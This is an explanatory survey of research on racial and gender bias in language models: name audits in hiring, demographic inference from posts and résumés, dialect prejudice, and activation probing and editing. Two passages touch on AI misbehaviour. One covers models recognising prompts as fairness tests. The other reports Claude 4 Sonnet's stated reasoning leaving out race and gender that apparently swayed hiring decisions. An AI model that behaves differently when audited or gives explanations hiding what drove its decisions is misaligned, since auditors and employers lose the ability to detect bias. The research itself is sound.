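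The scores still differed slightly in the same direction as Lukk's. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the difference Lukk found. That is equivalent to one application in 21 scoring a point higher because of the name. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall. They shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

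When two of the models reasoned before scoring, the advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This test was only exploratory, but it showed no sign that reasoning increases the effect of names.

### Could the study have missed an effect?

A study with too little data will also fail to find significant differences, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked how small an effect theirs could detect. They added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and tried to recover them, estimating a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. For gaps of 0.10 or less, the confidence intervals included zero, so the method couldn't reliably detect effects as small as Lukk's.

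They then used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a chosen size. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers set the limit at 0.067 places, Lukk's largest ranking effect. After collecting more hiring data, they estimated an effect of 0.008 places for Black names and ruled out one larger than 0.052. For hiring scores, they ruled out an effect larger than 0.084 points, just below Lukk's 0.09.

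These limits don't fully rule out Lukk's reversal. The precise ranking result is for Black names, while the penalty in Lukk's rankings fell mainly on Asian names. The ranking data for lending and triage weren't precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra hiring data after seeing the first results.

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that Lukk's reversal may also come partly from forcing models to rank similar requests instead of allowing ties. When they ran Lukk's requests through their five models, both results were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant.

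An application's position in the list had a clearer effect than the applicant's race or sex. Applications listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so the data support the paper's claim that the effect of order is comparable to that of demographics, but don't show that it is larger.

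A mistake in one of their checks shows how an audit can produce a false result. The schedule for this check assigned weaker applications to Black names, so rewording the instructions seemed to turn the small advantage for those names into a penalty of 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications, the new wording had an effect of only 0.01 points.

### Do models recognise the audit?

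Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the prompts they had just answered and asked what each request was for. In one version, a model chose from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words. The table shows the results for the rankings.

| The four applications | Rankings with all four tied | Identified as a fairness test from the options | Identified as one in the model's own words |
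|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always identified the obvious audits as tests. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so a tie doesn't show special caution about race. The models may have produced ties because the applications were otherwise identical, because the prompts looked like tests, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the models also described the hobby prompts as fairness tests.

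Models appeared to recognize fairness tests much more often when that was one of the answers they could choose. They chose it for 74% of the rankings in which all the names came from one group, even though those rankings couldn't test racial bias. When they answered in their own words, they rarely described a disguised audit as a fairness test, and never for single applications. Obvious recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the small effects in scores and yes-or-no decisions. However, a model's answer about a request's purpose may not reflect what influenced its decision.

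### What size of effect do current models show?

Race-associated names have small effects, on average, on recent models' yes-or-no hiring decisions about one candidate. In Gao's study, 11 of the 13 models released since 2024 had a gap of about one percentage point or less, and every significant gap favoured Black names. Vohra's five models had an average gap close to zero. These results don't establish a consistent preference for either group across current models.

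The effects are also small relative to those for human employers. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back only a few percent of applicants, so a gap of 3.2 points changed an applicant's chances a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of Gao's models, selected about 44% of candidates, so its gap of 1.04 points increased the chances of a candidate with a Black name by only about 2%. Across 100,000 applications, that would still be about 1,000 extra interviews.

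Names may still have larger effects when a prompt contains little else, as in the bicycle example, but the evidence for this comes mostly from older models. More realistic prompts may also change the results. For example, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions appeared when they added details about the employer.

A null result in a name audit means that changing the names had little average effect for the applications and instructions tested. The model may still have inferred race, since a model can encode race without using it. Name audits also don't test proxies other than names. If a model marks down graduates of a historically Black college, both copies of a graduate's résumé lose the same number of points, so comparing them doesn't reveal the penalty.

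## What can a language model still infer once names are removed?

An employer can delete the name, pronouns and date of birth from a résumé before a language model reads it. The applicant's college, clubs, languages, hobbies and writing style usually remain.

As with names, a model that can guess an applicant's sex or race when asked may not do so when it is only asked to score the application. Most published accuracy figures come from tests that asked the model to guess.

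### Guessing from ordinary posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer each user's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%).

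The researchers had no record of the users' real attributes, so they read the profiles, labelled what they could infer and kept the labels they were fairly sure of. They also chose forums where people were likely to give personal details. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader when the text contained enough clues for that reader to make an inference. Accuracy would probably be lower on a random person's posts.

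Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to delete the places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on medium-difficulty labels. The drop was smaller still on the hardest labels, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but this was a difference of one correct answer out of 13.

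Newer systems get similar scores on different tests. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% on the SynthPAI benchmark and 84.6% on PANDORA. According to *SPARC* (2026), language models playing invented people wrote the SynthPAI comments, so the 86.7% isn't comparable with GPT-4's 85.5% on real posts. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also warns that many such tests use curated text full of personal clues, while people's real activity is noisier.

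The prompts also encourage guessing. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a standard prompt that describes the model as an expert investigator, proposes "a guessing game" and asks for step-by-step reasoning. An employer's screening prompt would contain nothing like this.

### Guessing from a single chat

Models did much worse in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and paid participants who reported their own demographics. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to classify the user in 7,481 of these conversations. The table gives its F1 scores, which here are essentially the percentage of correct answers.

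| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule only for English proficiency and gender. It may still have had some information about the other attributes, since a model that correctly identifies some minority users can make more mistakes overall than a rule that ignores them all. Neplenbroek and colleagues also turned off the model's extended reasoning to save on computing.

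The result probably differs from Staab's mainly because one conversation gives fewer clues than a profile from a forum chosen for personal detail. The users also supplied the correct answers themselves, so the test included many attributes that no reader could have guessed.

### Does the topic or the group change the advice?

Neplenbroek and colleagues next tested whether an earlier conversation affects a model's advice. They took 34,532 conversations from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset and added a question to the end of each, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They used 50 questions in each of five areas: salary, medicine, law, government benefits and politics. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Since every conversation ended with the same questions, differences in a model's answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

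Average answers differed between many demographic groups, but not by much. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was $342 on average and $883 at most. For yes-or-no questions, the largest significant gap was 4.9 percentage points. Recommended salaries for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. But averages vary less than individual cases, so the smaller gaps between groups don't by themselves show that demographics are unimportant.

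A fairer comparison uses pairs of PRISM users. The researchers sorted the pairs by whether the two users had discussed the same topic and whether they belonged to the same group, then measured how far apart the model's answers were. These are the average differences in Gemma's salary recommendations:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

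A different topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while a different group adds only $4 to $25. Topic also had an effect in the other two models and the other four areas. But most of the difference remains even when two users share both a topic and a group. PRISM has only 22 broad topics, so two conversations on the same topic can still be very different.

The researchers also used regressions to predict the advice from the topic, the user's demographics and features such as politeness, emotion and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about job hunting or tight budgets led to lower ones. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

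The regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment Dataset, partly because of how the dataset was made. About three quarters of its conversations began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, and the researchers treated each prompt as a topic, so the "topic" included the exact wording of the user's first message.

Conversation topics can act as proxies for attributes such as age. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. The model needn't have inferred their age. It might recommend lower salaries to anyone looking for work, perhaps because job hunters seem to have less bargaining power.

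The study can't rule out an inference, however, because it sorts users by their actual group rather than the group the model might infer. Suppose a model gives job hunters lower salary figures because it assumes they are all young. Older job hunters would get the lower figures too, and the table would show an effect of topic. The results show that a user's real group makes little difference once the topic is known, but they don't explain why the topic matters. Topic also accounts for only part of the link between groups and advice, since adding it to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%.

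### What models encode without a request

Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma's and Llama's activations. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than guessing for almost every attribute. But even with just two equally common groups to distinguish, their best F1 scores were only around 70.

In another example, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) predicted the ages of SynthPAI's 300 invented authors from numbers that a model carries forward as it reads their comments. The predictions were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Models evidently encode some personal information without being asked to. Neither experiment tested whether models use that information to answer other questions.

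### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested the effect of style while keeping the meaning the same. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, then compared the probabilities the model gave words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because dialect and subject matter are often correlated in real life.

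The 12 models, which included versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. They linked it most strongly to jobs such as cook and guard, and linked standard English to jobs such as professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life imprisonment for 27.7% of the tweets in African American English and 22.8% of those in standard English. No court would decide a case from a tweet, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its likely size in a real decision.

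When the group was named, the words GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its strongest associations with speakers of the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, expressed more favourable attitudes towards African Americans than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. A developer who tested a model only by mentioning race could therefore miss its negative associations with the dialect.

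Later studies support the dialect effect more clearly than they support this contrast. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that all the models it tested had unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate Hofmann's paired tweets on 12 traits. All three favoured standard English, and the gaps mostly grew when both versions appeared together. The average effect grew by 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but some other versions of Llama didn't show an increase.

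Labelling the dialects often widened the side-by-side gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contrary to Hofmann's result, but Hofmann's prompts mentioned African Americans without including a tweet, while Kondapally's included both the tweet and the label. Kondapally and colleagues also asked about the content of the tweet, and some of the largest gaps were for articulation and incoherence, so the models' answers may partly have reflected grammar and spelling instead of a judgment of the person.

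Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models with words that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English made negative words about 17% more likely on average and positive words less likely. Dialect had only a modestly larger effect than a trivial change, such as saying that a person likes red instead of blue.

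Abdullah and Orji added two Nigerian varieties to test whether models respond to a speaker's identity or to the prestige of the dialect. Nigerian Pidgin made both negative and positive words more likely. For example, "loud" and "quiet" rose almost equally for roommates, so it isn't clear that the models judged Pidgin speakers harshly.

The paper also reports that models favour speakers of Nigerian Standard English as tenants but penalise them as neighbours and roommates. The penalty seems to come from averaging positive and negative words together, since for roommates this variety made negative words less likely and positive words slightly more likely.

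### Redacted résumés

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured both models' inferences and their hiring decisions. They wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women who are Chinese, Malay, Indian or white. This produced 4,000 versions with the same work experience and education as the originals. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

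When asked, models could infer ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.92 and gender with scores of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. In the hiring test, each model chose between a résumé with added details and the original. A model that ignored the details would choose each about half the time. For jobs that neither men nor women dominate, models chose the version with Chinese details 64.8% of the time, white 60.8%, Malay 59.3% and Indian 58.0%. Added details usually helped for all four groups, but Chinese details helped most.

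The details might be relevant to the job, as when a robotics club suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore tested four models on versions that differed only in languages, excluding jobs that explicitly required a particular language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

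Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could be useful in many jobs that don't require it. The white versions also listed two languages besides English, while most of the others listed one. A model might have rewarded useful skills, favoured an ethnic group or done both.

The study shows that the models could infer the attributes and that outcomes differed between groups. It doesn't show that the models used the attributes, because the researchers measured inference with a separate prompt that told the models to guess from stereotypes. The same problem arises with colleges, and researchers have tried to solve it by editing a model's activations.

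### How much would redaction have to remove?

Tan and colleagues also removed the added details step by step and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess again. Removing hobbies, volunteering and activities lowered its F1 score for gender from 0.98 to 0.47 but left its score for ethnicity at about 0.97. Removing languages as well reduced the ethnicity score to 0.13. An employer who wanted to hide both attributes would have to delete all of these details, including language skills that some jobs need. Real résumés would probably need more deletions, because Tan's team designed the rest of each test résumé to be neutral.

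Other clues have nothing to do with the job. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 real job seekers' profiles under 40 different names and asked for résumés in German. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell whether the original name was male or female, with an AUROC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.54.

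The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a form of *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which Leininger and colleagues had replaced with a combined form. The applicants hadn't chosen these words, and replacing them with a single term wouldn't remove any qualifications. Leaving the name out of the prompt that generates the résumé would prevent the leak. The researchers didn't test whether a hiring model would respond to the difference in wording.

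More selective redaction could preserve some of the useful content. Khan's system identifies the posts behind each inference, so a person could rewrite only those. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes removing personal clues that the text doesn't need for its purpose. An employer could change "netball captain" to "captain of a sports team", which keeps the evidence of leadership but says less about gender. This wouldn't work for Mandarin if the job involves Mandarin-speaking customers, because the clue is also a qualification for the job.

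Telling a model to ignore personal characteristics is simpler than redaction, but in Neplenbroek's study it reduced the differences only for political questions. To measure how much useful information redaction removes, researchers could redact real applications until a classifier can no longer recover the attribute, then check whether a hiring model predicts job performance less accurately. Tan's résumés can't be used for this test because the applicants are invented and have no job performance to predict.

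## Can probing and editing activations show that a language model uses an inferred attribute?

Suppose an employer deletes the names from its applicants' résumés before a language model reads them. Two of the résumés are identical except that one lists Howard University, a historically Black college, and the other lists Georgetown. If the model prefers one of them, it may have inferred the applicants' race, or it may have responded to something else about the colleges, such as their reputation. The decisions alone don't show which explanation is right. Researchers who can edit the model's activations can also leave the text unchanged, alter only what the activations encode about race, and see whether the decision changes.

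### The test in four steps

A language model splits text into words and parts of words, and each layer represents each of these as a list of a few thousand activations. We can treat this list, v, as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space, u, is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the projection v·u, which measures how far v lies along u.

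1. Find a direction that separates the groups, for example by subtracting the average activations for white applicants from those for Black applicants. Success rules out the possibility that the model has discarded the information.
2. Check that the direction responds to indirect cues. A direction learned from names should also separate applicants who differ only in their college or dialect. This rules out a direction that registers only particular names.
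3. Change the projection while the model makes a decision. If decisions about the two groups converge, the information was probably not sitting there unused.
4. Make equally large changes along random or unrelated directions. If these have little effect, the result of step 3 didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

The toy lender's second model, which carried the store card forward and then multiplied it by zero, would pass the first two steps and fail the third.

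Random directions are a weak control. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so editing the activation along it may change almost nothing. A stronger control is a direction for something else the model encodes strongly, such as the applicant's home state.

### Does the probe find the attribute or learn it?

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that label each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. They also gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They call predicting the random labels a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task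 minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe trained on the activations of an early language model scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about the language model, since it could learn almost any labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

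The same problem arises with colleges. Suppose a probe separates résumés that list Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, from those that list Georgetown or Emory. A researcher could regroup the colleges at random, with Howard and Emory on one side and Morehouse and Georgetown on the other. If a probe trained on the new groups separates them equally well, the original probe may only be recognising the four colleges.

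Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that activations may contain the information needed to predict the random labels. Activations encode which word they represent, so a high control score may not come from the probe's own capacity. A control is more useful if it targets a specific shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might succeed by recognising the position. For résumés, the simplest check is to test the probe on colleges missing from its training data.

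### What does it take to erase an attribute?

*LEACE* (2023) proves that, by the usual measures of error that probes are trained to minimise, a linear probe can do no better than giving everyone the same prediction if and only if every group has the same average activations. This is partly because a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activations. If those averages are the same, the probe's average score is also the same for every group.

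Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original activation vector and μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the activations so they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part from x. Residualization, which Kim and colleagues used on chest X-ray models, requires each person's attribute during the edit, whereas LEACE requires it only while fitting the formula.

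Erasing information at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recover it from other words. The LEACE paper therefore erased part-of-speech information at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. LLaMA 7B's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text, both without an edit and after erasing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between activations. The comparison with random erasure shows that the model relies on parts of speech, but a researcher with only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much.

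In another experiment, the team trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it read their biographies. Erasing gender from the activations lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the difference to 0.158. A test of whether a model uses an attribute should therefore leave the rest of the model unchanged.

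### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this kind of edit to hiring. They gave models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages across all four.

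With a simple prompt, the racial gaps in four open-weight models were below about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details about a real employer, such as Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some single instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Most of Gao's later models leaned the same way, but by much less.

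Asking the three closed models to explain their answers first removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Meta's page includes language about diversity, but deleting that language left gaps of a similar size.

To build the edit, Karvonen and Marks used the invented decision prompts from Tamkin's study. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by that activation's standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They then set b to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections and edited every activation vector as the model read the résumé:

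v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the group centres have projections of 5 and 1, so their midpoint, b, is 3. If a vector has a projection of 4.6, the edit subtracts 1.6u, which moves the projection to 3. A vector with a projection of 1.2 also moves to 3. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to u. Marshall and colleagues, who developed the method, call it affine concept editing. Setting the projection to 0 would also give every vector the same projection, but 0 lies outside the range between the two centres. In early trials, that simpler edit left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

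With the midpoint edit, racial and gender gaps in the open models were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The table also shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates the models accepted when the prompt included realistic details.

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
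| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, which also accepted many more candidates afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's rise of 13.5 points. With equally large groups and a gap of 12 points, raising the less favoured group's acceptance rate to match the other's would increase the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

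### Was the college effect an effect of race?

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, which limits differences in location. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Gaps reached 7.6 points across this experiment and another with a selective job at General Motors, and the edit typically reduced them to below 2.5.

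Karvonen and Marks accept that a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence that the models used race is that the edit worked even though its directions came from a separate dataset unrelated to these colleges. If the models had favoured Howard only for its academic reputation, editing a direction that separates Black names from white names should have had little effect.

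This argument makes it plausible that the model inferred race, but there are other possible explanations. Names are also associated with class and family background, and the direction may include those associations. The edit changes the activations for every word, including the college's name, so it may have degraded the model's general information about Howard. Karvonen and Marks describe the edit as specific to race, but their formula changes the race and gender directions together. Morehouse is a men's college, so some of the reduction could come from changing the gender direction. Their main results also include no comparison with random directions.

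Researchers could also test the same edit on two colleges that differ in prestige but have similar proportions of Black students. If the model still preferred the more prestigious college, even though the edit removed the gap between Howard and Georgetown, general damage would be a much less likely explanation.

### Reasoning that never mentions race

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender, even under conditions with significant gaps. However, the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, so the models had little room to mention everything that mattered.

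Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason at length, provides a stronger test. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed its decision, but none of its reasoning about those résumés acknowledged race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her government experience as transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government.

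Some of the 63 changes may have been due to chance, since small differences in a prompt can change a close decision. But chance doesn't explain the average gap, so the model's stated reasoning must have left out something that influenced at least some decisions, and an employer who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

### Learning a subspace for race

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched for a larger part of the activations that carries race. They asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names were the only sign of race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names, the opposite of the preference in the larger models Karvonen tested.

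Their method learns a subspace, which is a set of directions, by swapping information between applicants. It replaces the part of one applicant's activations that lies in the subspace with the same part from another applicant:

new activations = first applicant's part outside the subspace + second applicant's part inside it

Training adjusts the subspace to make the model's answer match the one it would give if the first applicant had the second's name but kept their own qualifications. With the best subspaces, Gemma gave that answer 84% to 85% of the time. These subspaces had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the total.

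Nguyen and Tan then replaced the race part with its average over all races, or removed it. They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants of four races and calculating how much the decisions varied. A score of 0 means race never changed the decision, and 50 means the model always accepted applicants of two races and rejected those of the other two.

| Edit to Gemma | Admissions: bias | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias | Hiring: accepted |
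|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Average the race subspace | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Remove the race subspace | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Remove a random subspace | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging reduced bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The model scored 0 where it had started rejecting everyone, so those scores are not successes. For the same reason, the random control mainly shows that removing a quarter of the dimensions can break the model. It doesn't show that the gentler averaging edit affected only race.

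The subspace transferred poorly. When Nguyen and Tan rewrote the admissions prompt as a bulleted list, averaging reduced the bias score from 9.5 to 3.1, but acceptance fell from 41% to 4%. Using the admissions subspace for hiring worked better, reducing the score from 7.3 to 2.7. But removing a random subspace reduced it to 4.0 without a collapse in acceptance, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but didn't work for hiring.

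Karvonen and Marks's directions, by contrast, came from short invented prompts but still worked on real résumés. Their models were much larger, which may have helped. A single direction based on group averages may also include fewer details specific to one prompt than 500 dimensions trained to reproduce that prompt's answers.

### Editing individual neurons

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) edited individual neurons, the units inside a layer whose outputs add up to the layer's effect on the activations. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

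Hu and colleagues trained one probe on notes that named the patient's race and another on notes with indirect cues. They then looked for neurons that pushed the activations in each probe's direction. The two probes captured partly different concepts. For white patients, the indirect probe pointed towards words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among those patients in the notes.

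The researchers reversed the chosen neurons' effects and retested the models on notes they had misclassified. Editing the neurons identified from the explicit notes removed the most common wrong answer in all three models. At the lowest edit strength tested, Qwen classified all of these patients correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Editing the neurons identified from the indirect notes left a substantial part of the error in every model. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate when an edit blocks one indirect cue.

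The success with explicit neurons is weak evidence about what the model infers. Many of these neurons directly promote words such as "Asian", so reversing them makes that answer less likely whatever the model has inferred. The task was also to state the patient's race, whereas a proxy matters most when a model is deciding something else. Still, the results suggest that silencing a few neurons with recognisable labels won't reliably remove an attribute that the model infers from indirect cues.

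### Indirect cues and a random control

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) came closest to completing all four steps, though for film recommendations. Yan, Wu and Le wrote conversations that differed only in indirect cues, such as a reference to Kwanzaa or slang, and ended each with a request for five films. Cues suggesting that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues suggesting a white user did not change any model's recommendations.

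For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues measured the difference in activations just before the answer. In the conditions with clear effects, larger differences correlated with larger changes in the recommendations (up to 0.87). They then averaged these differences into a direction and removed it in three of the models.

In Qwen3-8B, in conversations with cues for both race and age, the strongest edit reduced the share of films that matched racial stereotypes by 12.8 percentage points, or about two fewer such films in every three lists. An edit of the same size in a random direction changed the share by 0.1 points. The race edit also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics.

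This is good evidence that the direction affects the recommendations, but the direction may represent the subject of the conversation instead of the user's race. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get recommendations for films about Black families because the model continues the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the model infers who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic can explain more of a model's advice than the user's actual group does.

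| Study | Indirect cue | Decision about a person? | Control for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Yes | No random direction in the main results |
| Nguyen and Tan | Name | Yes | Random subspace, which often broke the model |
| Hu and colleagues | Language or country | No, the model named the patient's race | A second set of race-related neurons |
| Yan and colleagues | Cultural references or slang | No, it recommended films | Random direction, with almost no effect |

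None of the four completes every step for a decision about a person.

### When an edit misses the information

Suppose a model represents men as 0 on some direction, half the women as −1 and the other half as 1. The averages for men and women are equal, so a linear probe trained in the usual way finds no difference between them, and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. A later layer could still identify every woman by taking the absolute value. Information about race did survive linear erasure in Kim's chest X-ray models.

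*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a related problem in Llama-2-7B. The researchers edited activations to make the model prefer words of the other gender, then trained new probes to recover the original gender. Three simpler edits changed the model's word preferences but raised the probes' accuracy from 78% to between 89% and 99%, perhaps because the edits themselves left a trace. A nonlinear method reduced the accuracy to 63%, but it also lowered probe accuracy on the person's profession from 56% to 50%.

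A model can also store the same information in several places. If an edit removes only one copy, the model may use another and make the same decision. Editing every layer, as LEACE and Karvonen's method do, reduces this risk. Training new probes on the edited activations shows how much of the information remains, but Yan and colleagues didn't include that check.

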